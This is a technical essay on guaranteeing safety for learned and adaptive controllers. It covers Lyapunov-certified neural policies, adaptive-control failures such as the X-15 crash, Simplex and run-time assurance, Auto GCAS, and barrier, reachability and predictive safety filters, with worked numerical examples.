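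Solving a planning problem at every step can take too long on a small onboard computer, so approximate predictive control replaces the planner with a network trained to copy its decisions. The network runs in a short, constant time, but its copying errors weaken the planner's guarantee. In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) instead train the policy directly by simulating the closed loop and adjusting the network to reduce cost and constraint violations. They claim that a finite number of training samples can guarantee constraint satisfaction without any correction during operation.

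Their proof assumes a limit on how steeply the dynamics, the constraint functions and the policy can change, so that what holds at one sampled state carries over to nearby states. It also assumes that a suitable sequence of actions exists from every permitted starting state. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples increased. The dynamics they analyse have no disturbance term, so an aircraft in gusty wind would need an additional margin.

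### Training a policy and its proof together

When a network is the whole policy, engineers can train a second network, or a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients, to serve as its Lyapunov function. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, do this in a loop:

1. Choose a candidate policy and a candidate function $V$, built so that $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
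2. Search for counterexamples, states from which $V$ does not fall fast enough. The search starts at many random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Retrain the policy and $V$ on all the counterexamples found so far, and return to step 2.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier that checks every state in the region instead of a sample. If the verifier succeeds, the result is a proof.

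Earlier methods ran a slow verifier during training to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues showed that the fast search is good enough for training, so the verifier can run afterward. It is still needed because the search can miss violations.

They also changed the condition that the verifier checks. Within a chosen box $\mathcal{B}$ of states, it is

$$V(x_k) < \rho \;\Rightarrow\; V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k) \;\text{ and }\; x_{k+1} \in \mathcal{B}$$

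where $\kappa$ is the required rate of decrease. The states with $V(x) < \rho$ form the certified part of the region of attraction. Most earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box.

The one-variable loop shows why this matters. In this example, the actuator is limited to 0.3, there is no disturbance, and $V(x) = x^2$ on the box from −2 to 2. At $x = 1.8$ the strongest correction leads to $1.2 \times 1.8 - 0.3 = 1.86$, so $V$ rises. Retraining cannot remove this counterexample, since no policy can bring the state back from beyond 1.5 with that actuator. Under the older condition, search and retraining would never finish. The new condition does not apply to such states. With $\kappa = 0.1$, it certifies every state within 1.19 of zero, while the true region of attraction extends to 1.5.

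Yang and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane. The search could always find counterexamples under the older condition, but training succeeded under the new one. They also certified controllers that do not receive the full state, including a quadrotor that holds its height using six lidar distance readings. A network estimates the state, and the proof covers both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

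In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) make verification easier by training on small boxes of states instead of single points. For each box, they compute a guaranteed upper limit on the violation of the stability condition and train the networks to reduce it. They split any box that remains unproved, and the final check can reuse the resulting boxes.

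| Simulated plant | Variables in the proof | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 seconds | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The growth figures look more dramatic than they are because volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region that is 1.9 times wider in every direction has about 164 times the volume. The same caution applies to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which reports certified regions from 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of its baselines. Its method uses Vladimir Zubov's theorem. The theorem's conditions are stricter than Lyapunov's but describe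 the true region of attraction exactly, so training has a definite target boundary.

By 2026, researchers had proved stability for somewhat larger systems. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a tracking controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. It proves contraction, meaning that any two trajectories move closer together, over a region with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Some simulated trajectories left that region and later returned, but the proof did not cover them while they were outside. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) verifies the stability conditions and then expands the certified region step by step. Ten state variables is still few for a real machine. A rigid aircraft has twelve, not counting those for its engines, actuators and sensors.

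The more serious limitation is that the proofs of both Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume known plant dynamics. The only uncertainty in Yang and colleagues' proof is the system's starting state. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* lists guarantees under disturbances, such as a strong gust of wind, as future work for the team.

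The omission matters even in the one-variable loop. From the certified state of 1.19, a steady push of 0.1 moves the state to about 1.23 at the next step and further out after that, because the actuator can hold only deviations of up to 1 under that disturbance. The certificate was correct for the plant it described, but it included states from which a mild wind would cause a loss of control.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits the slope of its networks and allows violations of the decrease condition on the Lyapunov function $V$ only in a small region around the target. Some of its verification runs for a robot arm took more than 12 hours. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does not assume known dynamics. It identifies a model from measurements, then trains and verifies the policy. Its solver has a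 finite tolerance, so it cannot check states arbitrarily close to the target, where $V$ changes very little. A separate calculation covers that region.

A proof about an identified model still has to account for the difference between the model and the machine. The same is true of a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), where verifiers must certify the stability of a neural controller for a planar quadrotor. To keep the problem manageable, a small network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. A successful verification proves stability only for the approximated dynamics, and it applies to a real quadrotor only if the proof also includes a bound on the network's error.

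### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires the least knowledge of the plant, and it produced the drone-racing policy that beat strong optimal controllers. It is the natural choice when engineers can state the task but cannot specify a good reference path or a tractable planning problem. The designer has to add any guarantee separately.

One common addition is a limit on the expected cost of violations:

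$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots\,] \le d$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost of any violation at step $k$, and $d$ is the permitted total. Like an average reward, this limit allows failures in rare conditions. If a crash has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.001, a policy may crash every time it meets a certain kind of gust, provided such gusts strike no more than one flight in a thousand. Randomising the simulator's parameters during training makes a policy less sensitive to modelling errors, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the resulting loss of performance is hard to predict.

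A designer can also hold the finished policy fixed and search for a Lyapunov function that proves it stable. A proof found this way is as valid as any other. If the search fails, the policy may still be stable, because a function that proves it may not have the form the designer chose. In practice, designers more commonly put a safety filter around the policy.

For a plant with a reasonably good physical model, the evidence favours learning only the forces that the model leaves out. This method has worked on real drones after training on minutes of data, and its stability condition shows which error matters. Controllers trained with a Lyapunov function have stronger stability certificates, but so far these mostly cover small simulated plants without wind.

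### Learning during operation

Most of these proofs apply to a controller that no longer changes. A controller that keeps learning can cope with damage or a shift in load, but its updates form another feedback loop, which can become unstable. Engineers learned this long before neural networks, from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space. A given movement of its control surfaces had little effect in thin air and a strong effect in a fast dive, so no fixed gain (the strength of the controller's correction) suited all flight conditions. The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that raised its gain until the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, then lowered it slightly. This kept the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate,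 and the system worked on dozens of flights.

On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew that aircraft to 266,000 feet (81 kilometres). An electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and began to spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, with enough height to recover. The MH-96 then went into a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke up, killing him.

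NASA's accident board attributed the original deviation to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, so the adaptive controller, the MH-96, did not start the accident, but it did prevent recovery. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) recreated the flight in simulation. The MH-96's rule for changing its gain had no stability proof. In the simulation, a later type of adaptive controller, designed from a Lyapunov function, kept control where the MH-96 lost it, although the researchers already knew which failure to test.

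By the early 1980s researchers had stability proofs for such adaptive controllers. The proofs assumed that the plant matched a model of known form, with only its coefficients unknown. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen otherwise. Their controller assumed a simple first-order plant, but the simulated plant had an additional fast part:

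$$\frac{2}{s+1} \times \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}$$

The first factor is the assumed plant, written as a transfer function, in which $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The second factor describes dynamics about fifteen times faster, such as those of an actuator, which most engineers would leave out of a model. Negative feedback is stable at any gain with the first factor alone, but with both factors the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 17. At 16.1 radians per second, the output lags the input by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the error instead of reducing it.

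Nothing keeps an adaptive controller below this limit if its design doesn't account for it. Rohrs and colleagues made the loop unstable with a command containing a sine wave at that frequency. They also made it unstable with a steady command and a small sine-wave disturbance, which caused the gain to drift slowly upwards until the loop failed.

The drift is easy to reproduce in the one-variable loop. Let the controller apply $u_k = -g_k x_k$, starting from $g = 0.7$, and strengthen its correction whenever the state is not zero:

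$$g_{k+1} = g_k + 0.1\,x_k^2$$

Under a steady push of 0.1, the state settles near $0.1/(g - 0.2)$. It never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. Over about 2,600 steps, the gain climbs from 0.7 to 2.2 while the deviation shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, so the controller seems to be improving. Above a gain of 2.2, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it corrects, and the loop is unstable.

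There are several established remedies, each with a drawback. One is a dead zone, which stops the controller from adapting when the error is small. If the controller updates only when $|x|$ exceeds 0.2, the steady push of 0.1 leaves the gain at 0.7. But the deviation then never falls below 0.2. The threshold also depends on the assumed disturbance, so a steady push of 0.5 would still drive the gain past 2.2.

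Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards zero. Changing the update to $g_{k+1} = g_k + 0.1\,(x_k^2 - 0.05\,g_k)$ makes the gain settle near 0.73 under the same push. When the push stops, however, the gain leaks away until it is too weak to stabilise the plant. The state then swings away from the target, which increases the gain again. After a series of these swings, the state settles 0.1 away from the target, even with no disturbance.

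Projection confines the gain to a range fixed in advance. If engineers know that the plant's growth factor lies between 1.0 and 1.4, they can restrict the gain to between 0.9 and 1.5. Every combination then at least halves the deviation at each step, before adding the disturbance, so the deviation ends within 0.2 however the gain moves inside its range. This guarantee is the strongest of the three, but it requires the most knowledge of the plant. If a fault raised the growth factor to 2.6, even the largest permitted gain could not stabilise the plant. With more than one state variable, switching between gains that are each stable on their own can also destabilise the plant, so the designer needs a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every permitted gain.

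Adaptation also depends on the information the controller receives. Karl Johan Åström (1983), analysing an early version of the Rohrs examples, argued that adaptation behaves well when the command contains enough slow variation, at frequencies where the simple model is accurate. An aircraft on a steady course does not provide that variation, and adding it deliberately uses fuel, makes the flight less comfortable and reduces precision. Slower adaptation also helps separate the updates from fast unmodelled dynamics, but it delays the response to a sudden failure.

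Neural-Fly follows this tradition, since its network stays fixed, only a few coefficients change, and the update includes a leakage term. Updating a whole network in flight is much harder to justify because nobody knows a safe range for thousands of weights. Repeating the proof after every update is also too slow. Shi and colleagues needed 49 seconds for the planar quadrotor, which is about 1,000 control steps in a loop that runs 20 times a second. Schoellig and colleagues describe event-triggered learning, in which the system updates its model only when the model has become too inaccurate. That would reduce the number of proofs, but the old controller would still have to keep the plant safe while each one ran.

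Researchers still lack a method that certifies a useful region of attraction for a plant with dozens of state variables, under disturbances and model error, and keeps the certificate valid while the controller learns.

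## Adding a safety filter and a backup controller

Engineers can use a learned policy that they can't prove safe if a safety filter replaces every action that would take the plant out of a known invariant set. The safety proof then covers the filter's check, the replacement action and the plant. It requires no assumptions about the policy, which could be a large neural network, a controller that is still learning or a human pilot.

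The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach run-time assurance. It points out that verifying safety gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the policy changes. This matters most for a controller that learns while in service.

### Simplex

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one and switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it, in a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

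*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They run the fast program under a timer, allow it only to rearrange the items, and check that its output is in order. If the fast program is late or its output is out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct.

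A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's answer is to check its consequence instead. A command is acceptable if the trusted controller could still recover from the state it leads to. Let $S$ be a set that is invariant under the backup controller $u_b$ and lies within the safety constraints. The applied action is

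$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{des}}, w) \in S \text{ for every permitted } w \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action the policy requests. If the plant starts in $S$, it stays there.

In the one-variable loop with an actuator limit of 0.3 and disturbances of up to 0.1, the backup $-0.7x$, capped at the actuator limit, keeps the state within ±1 if it starts there. The filter therefore accepts a requested input $u_{\text{des}}$ if $|1.2x + u_{\text{des}}| + 0.1 \le 1$. At $x = 0.5$, it accepts a request of +0.2 even though this pushes the state away from zero, because the backup could still keep the state within ±1 afterward. At $x = 0.8$, it rejects a request of zero because the state could reach 1.06. The backup applies −0.3 instead, and the state falls to 0.76 or less.

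Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The design depends on three properties that Sha says engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design assumes. The first two could fail if the network and the simple controller share a processor, for instance if the network uses so much memory or computing time that the simple controller cannot run.

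The backup also has to be simple. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise the article's argument that splitting a development budget between several versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable. The system needs a simple, reliable core that covers the critical functions. A second neural network trained on different data would add diversity without providing that core.

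### The F-16 that recovered itself

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues put the turn at nearly 9 g, while The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives up to 8.4 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its engine was in full afterburner, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

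The Air Force had fitted Auto GCAS to the aircraft less than two years earlier. By September 2016, AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* credited it with saving four lives.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unproven controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with stored terrain data plus a buffer. It does this instead of storing a map of every safe state. When the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, it starts the recovery. The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and then pulls up at five times gravity. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

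Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. For each recovery, they measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From these tests they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

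The same question arises for a learned policy, but some of these answers do not apply. If Auto GCAS detects a fault in its own data and disengages, a trained pilot normally still has control, whereas a filter around a neural network that disengages leaves the unproven network in sole control.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

To intervene as late as possible, a filter must use the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the plant within its constraints. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call a filter "least-restrictive" if it overrides only actions that would immediately take the plant out of this set.

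Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after a type of partial differential equation, computes the set directly. Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin by which the state $x$ meets the constraints, negative if it breaks them. The value function is the smallest margin on the way under the best possible control:

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\; \inf_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x(t))$$

If $V(x)$ is negative, the plant will break a constraint whatever the controller does. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. If there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst permitted one at each moment.

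For the braking vehicle, the margin $\ell$ is the gap $d$. The best action is full braking, and with an adverse acceleration of 1 m/s² the smallest gap is the one left when the vehicle stops. The value function is therefore

$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

and the safe set is $d \ge v^2/8$, as before. Few plants allow such a short answer. In general, a computer finds $V$ on a grid of states by solving an equation that Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give for a plant without disturbances:

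$$0 = \min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x),\; \max_{u}\, \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u)\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. The second ensures that the best action can keep the value from falling. The filter passes the policy's action while $V(x)$ is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it applies the action that increases $V$ fastest or, if none increases it, the one that holds it steady.

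Almost all the computing happens before operation, since looking up a stored value of $V$ takes very little. Wabersich and colleagues computed $V$ for a pendulum with two state variables on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, a system with six state variables would need a trillion grid points. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues used this type of calculation for the safe sets in their quadrotor tests, restricting it to the vehicle's vertical motion.

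### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits for the edge of the safe set must then act abruptly. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the plant may approach the edge. Consider a plant of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g_1(x)\,u + g_2(x)\,w$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. Let $h(x) \ge 0$ describe the safe set. At each moment, the filter solves

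$$\min_{u \in \mathcal U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u,w) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \;\text{ for all } w \in \mathcal W$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far inside the safe set, $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. On the edge, $\alpha(h) = 0$, so $h$ must not fall and the plant cannot leave the safe set. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's output among those that meet this condition.

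For the vehicle, let $b = d - v^2/8$. The gap shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so $\dot d = -v$, and the speed changes as $\dot v = u + w$, where $w$ is at most 1 m/s². Differentiating $b$ gives

$$\dot b = \dot d - \frac{v}{4}\,\dot v = -v - \frac{v}{4}(u + w)$$

The worst disturbance is $w = 1$. Taking $\alpha(b) = b$, which means a rate constant of 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$-v - \frac{v}{4}(u + 1) \ge -b$$

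and solving for the action gives

$$u \le -5 + \frac{4b}{v}$$

At constant speed, the vehicle has $b/v$ seconds left before it must brake fully, which corresponds to the time available in Auto GCAS. Each of these seconds raises the permitted acceleration by 4 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, no time is left and the limit is −5 m/s², the vehicle's maximum braking. The vehicle can therefore always meet the condition from inside the set.

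At 20 m/s with a gap of 70 metres, $b$ is $70 - 50 = 20$ metres, and the permitted acceleration is at most

$$-5 + \frac{4 \times 20}{20} = -1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the policy commands +1 m/s², the filter overrides it and brakes gently at 1 m/s², but it leaves a command of −2 m/s² unchanged.

If the measured gap may be 2 metres too long, as in the camera example, the filter has to assume that $b$ is only 18 metres, which changes the limit to $-5 + 72/20 = -1.4$ m/s². If the gap is exact but the true speed could be 20.5 m/s, the limit is about −1.6 m/s², so a speed error of 0.5 m/s lowers the limit more than a 2-metre gap error does. At this speed, a delay of a tenth of a second is enough to make the measured gap about 2 metres too long.

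The online calculation is small. For the vehicle, it means taking the lower of two numbers, and for most plants it means solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly and reliably. Finding $h$ is harder. The gap alone would not work as $h$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. Hobbs and colleagues say the main challenge is finding a large control invariant set. For plants with polynomial equations, software can search for suitable functions, though this takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

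The Robotarium is a robotics laboratory where outside users send in code over the internet to drive a group of small wheeled robots. The staff cannot check every program, so a barrier filter keeps the robots from colliding and otherwise changes the commands as little as possible. The safe set is easy to find because the robots' planning model is simple.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. At each step, it looks for a plan that starts with an action close to the policy's request and ends somewhere safe:

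$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathcal X,\quad u_i \in \mathcal U,\quad x_N \in S_f$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the set of states that meet the constraints, $N$ is the length of the plan in steps, and $S_f$ is a small invariant set that engineers already know. For a ground vehicle, $S_f$ can be the set of states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop, $S_f$ can be the set of states along a circular path in clear airspace.

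As in model predictive control, the filter applies only the first action and then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan in time, it continues with the previous one, which still leads to $S_f$. Under disturbances, the plan also needs the margins used in robust predictive control.

The length of the plan limits which states the filter can certify as safe. In the worst case the vehicle slows at 4 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s takes five seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. A filter that plans only 20 steps ahead can plan a stop only from 8 m/s or less. At 20 m/s it finds no plan, even if the road is empty for a kilometre. A larger final set would help, but finding one requires the work the method was meant to avoid.

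Simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does, takes less computation than searching for a plan. Engineers can also apply barrier conditions along the simulated manoeuvre, which makes the intervention gradual without requiring a formula for a large safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe this combination and warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

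### Choosing a filter

Wabersich and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with limits on its angle, speed and motor torque. For six seconds, the requested torque alternated between its two extremes to drive the pendulum out of bounds. Every filter kept the pendulum safe. They also tested a simple switching filter, whose safe set came from a standard linear controller. That set covered only a small part of the permitted states, and the filter switched rapidly at the set's edge.

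The Hamilton-Jacobi filter had a much larger safe set and switched less. The barrier filter removed the rapid switching, but its hand-derived safe set was smaller than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter's. The predictive filter with a 20-step plan had a large safe set and acted smoothly, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. With a two-step plan, it changed the requested torque more than any other filter.

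| Filter | Work before operation | Work at each step | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Solve for the value function on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up a value | Plants with a few state variables and fixed constraints |
| Control barrier function | Find a valid barrier, often by hand | Solve a small optimisation | Fast loops and small computers, where smooth action matters |
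| Predictive | Find a small final safe set | Optimise a whole plan | Plants with more state variables or changing constraints, and a fast computer |

None of these filters performed nearly as well as an ideal filter given all future requests in advance. The ideal filter overrode the policy for less than two seconds at the start, moving the pendulum to a position from which it could safely follow every later request. A filter in operation can't be given those requests ahead of time, so it repeatedly sacrifices performance for safety. The pendulum results suggest that some of the tradeoff between performance and safety remains, although Hobbs and colleagues say run-time assurance lets designers sidestep it.

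A filter also adds software, hardware and testing, and each new component can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a filter if a simple controller would be enough or if engineers can fully verify the main controller.

### When no action passes

If a sudden event puts the vehicle at 20 m/s and 45 metres from the obstacle, then $b = -5$ and the barrier condition requires braking at 6 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The optimisation has no solution, and software that doesn't handle this case may return an error or repeat an old command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, ideally one that brings the plant back into the safe set. Here, the backup would be full braking, which avoids a collision if the disturbance is milder than the assumed worst case.

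Two constraints can also conflict even though each is reasonable alone. Suppose a lorry is following the vehicle closely, and a second barrier forbids braking harder than 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and 55 metres from the obstacle, the first barrier requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, so no action satisfies both. Engineers can avoid the conflict by computing one safe set for both constraints. With braking limited to 3 m/s² and an adverse acceleration of 1, the vehicle needs

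$$\frac{400}{2 \times (3-1)} = 100 \text{ metres}$$

and has to start slowing down much earlier. The alternative is to rank the constraints. One aircraft architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most urgent threat first, so it may climb away from the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Combining the threats in one calculation gives better manoeuvres but costs more to develop.

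A backup controller may also have a valid safe set and still take too long to return the plant to normal conditions. An invariant set guarantees only that the plant will not leave it, but the time to recover can be just as important when a motor is overheating or fuel is limited. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing Simplex designs set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory.

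### Rapid switching

Suppose the vehicle starts 70 metres away at 20 m/s, the road is level, and the policy keeps requesting +1 m/s². A Simplex filter that checks ten times a second lets the vehicle accelerate for 0.7 seconds, then brakes fully. Without an adverse slope, the vehicle brakes harder than the worst case assumes, so during braking the margin $b$ grows by a quarter of the vehicle's speed each second. The filter soon returns control to the policy, which accelerates again and uses up the margin five times as fast as braking builds it up. The vehicle settles into about five steps of full braking for every step of acceleration, which is hard on the brakes and the passengers.

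The usual fix is to keep the backup in control for longer. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. If the vehicle's backup had to restore 5 metres of margin before releasing control, each cycle at 20 m/s would last over a second instead of about 0.6 seconds, but the policy would still cause the cycling.

The barrier filter avoids the cycle. In the same situation, it starts braking at 1 m/s² and increases this smoothly to about 3.5 m/s² over three seconds. However, it reacts to noise, and does so more strongly at low speed. An error of one metre in the gap changes the permitted acceleration by $4/v$, which is 0.2 m/s² at 20 m/s but 2 m/s² at 2 m/s. A designer may need to smooth the measured gap at low speed, which adds a delay that the design must allow for.

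### Excessive caution

The drawback of the smoother response is that it begins earlier. At 20 m/s, the barrier filter accepts a request for +1 m/s² only if the gap is at least 80 metres, although the safe set includes gaps down to 50 metres. Raising the rate constant from 1 to 3 per second reduces the required gap to 60 metres, but the braking then builds up faster and the same noise has three times the effect.

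Overly cautious worst-case bounds cause a more serious problem, because a system can satisfy every constraint and still fail at its task. Hsu and colleagues recall early robots that froze in crowds, and prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they found no merge they judged safe. Engineers can detect this overcaution by recording how often, how early and how strongly the filter intervenes. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose smaller buffers for low-level flying, which give less protection.

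One remedy is to adjust the bound during operation. If the vehicle can establish that the road is nearly level and the adverse acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², it needs only about 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 50. But this becomes dangerous if the bound has to grow again. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and is already 42 metres from an obstacle when it reaches a 10% downhill slope, it will hit the obstacle at 8 m/s even under full braking. An adaptive filter therefore needs advance warning of worse conditions, perhaps from a map, or a limit on how quickly they can arrive. Constraints can also change abruptly, for example when a new no-fly zone overlaps the set in which the backup was safe. The old proof no longer applies, and the system needs a new safe set or a redesigned backup.

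### A wrong model

The filter and its backup depend on a model of the plant, so damage to the plant can invalidate both. Simplex was designed for software faults, but Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change the plant's dynamics so much that the original design no longer works. They propose a more robust architecture for simultaneous software and physical failures.

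Suppose wear has reduced the vehicle's braking force by a fifth and the road slopes downhill, adding 1 m/s² of acceleration. The vehicle then needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, as it did with a heavy load on the same slope. At 70 metres it could still stop if it braked fully at once. But the barrier filter, which uses the old model, commands only 1 m/s² of braking. The worn brakes deliver 0.8 m/s², less than the slope adds, so the vehicle speeds up. By the time the filter commands full braking, a collision is unavoidable.

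If the model is correct, $b$ never falls during full braking, so a fall shows that the model is wrong, but too late to help. During gentle braking, the shortfall is only 0.2 m/s², which looks like the effect of a slight slope. Designers therefore have to include weak brakes in the original bound, or test the brakes before the vehicle depends on them. Fault detection addresses the separate question of when a monitor should treat the model as unreliable and trigger the backup.

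### A filter that shares the policy's perception

The calculations so far assume that the filter receives a measured gap with a known error. If a camera network misses the obstacle altogether, a filter that uses the same network has no gap to check and permits any acceleration, so it adds no protection against this fault even if its proof is sound. The policy also receives no sign of the obstacle and accelerates. The logs contain no interventions, conflicts or switching, just as they would on an empty road.

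Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem because the pilot and the system rely on different information. The pilot uses sight and instruments, while the system combines stored terrain data with the aircraft's navigation data. Still, its designers worried that a failure of the navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. They added hardware and software checks so that no single failure of this kind would trigger a manoeuvre.

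Designers can apply the same principle to a vehicle by using radar for the filter and a camera for the policy. The filter needs only the distance and speed of whatever is ahead, so its sensor can be much simpler than the policy's. As with any second sensor, the radar can still raise false alarms, and some failures can affect both it and the camera.

When measurement error has a known bound, the measurement-robust barriers of Dean, Taylor and colleagues add that bound to the filter's condition. Some researchers train the filter itself, which may take camera images as input. Learning can also replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability when a plant has too many state variables. Hsu and colleagues count learned certificates and reinforcement learning against an adversary among these data-driven methods, but caution that such methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees. A learned filter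 may well prevent more accidents than no filter, but it is another network that can be wrong on unfamiliar images, so it cannot serve as the simple core that Sha calls for.

### Training with the filter in place

A filter changes which states the policy encounters. If the policy was trained without the filter, its training may not have covered the states that follow an override, and it can then perform badly even though the plant stays safe. Designers can instead train the policy with the filter running, which also protects the hardware while the policy learns.

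Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect safety filter, a designer can train a policy for performance alone, and the best filtered policy will perform as well as the best policy designed to be both safe and effective. Real filters are more restrictive. Schoellig and colleagues list filters and barrier functions among the sources of safety for model-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains partly on a learned model of the plant. The filter's safety proof then has to account for that model's error.

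Training behind a filter can also make a policy dependent on it. If the filter always brakes in time, the vehicle's policy may not learn to brake, and may command +1 m/s² all the way to the obstacle. It would perform well in training but crash if the filter failed. Penalising each override during training discourages this dependence, and testing the policy in simulation without the filter reveals it. Hobbs and colleagues think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use run-time assurance, and describe the best way to use filters in training as an open question.

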